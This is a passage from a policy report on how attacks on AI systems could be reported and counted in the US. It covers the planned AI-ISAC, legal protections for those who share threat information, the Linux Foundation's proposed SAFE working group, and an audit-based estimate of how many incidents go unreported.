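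The US government planned a separate information-sharing and analysis centre for AI, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned it jointly to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026 a senior CISA official called the plan "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). None of the later accounts cited here reports a launch. CISA (2025) had already published a playbook for partners who want to share information about AI-related incidents voluntarily. The newer Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles software flaws that AI models discover, not attacks on assistants, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

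Legal protection for those who report is also unsettled. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that a new federal council for sharing threat information lacks its predecessor's liability protections. In November 2026 the president's AI task force discussed how to let critical infrastructure operators report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire the following month.

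The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the proposal closest to ASRS, a draft by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and others for confidential reporting of AI security incidents and near misses. The working group might also publish reusable tests and detection rules, which other organisations could use for test instructions and log searches. The draft was still open for comment in August 2026. Kumar and colleagues also cite a common reporting framework for AI incidents that the OECD proposed in 2025. Common fields would make records easier to compare and duplicates easier to find, but would not capture unreported cases.

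A random audit could make it possible to estimate the total number of incidents from the reports such a scheme receives. Suppose auditors find 20 incidents in a random sample of organisations, and victims had reported four of them to the scheme. Victims seem to report about one incident in five, so if the scheme received 60 genuine reports that year, the total was probably around 300. This is the fish-counting method again, but it works better here because one of the two lists comes from a random sample instead of the same news stories. With only 20 audited incidents, the estimate would be rough, with a range of about 140 to 740, and it would still leave out incidents that neither the victims nor the auditors could detect.
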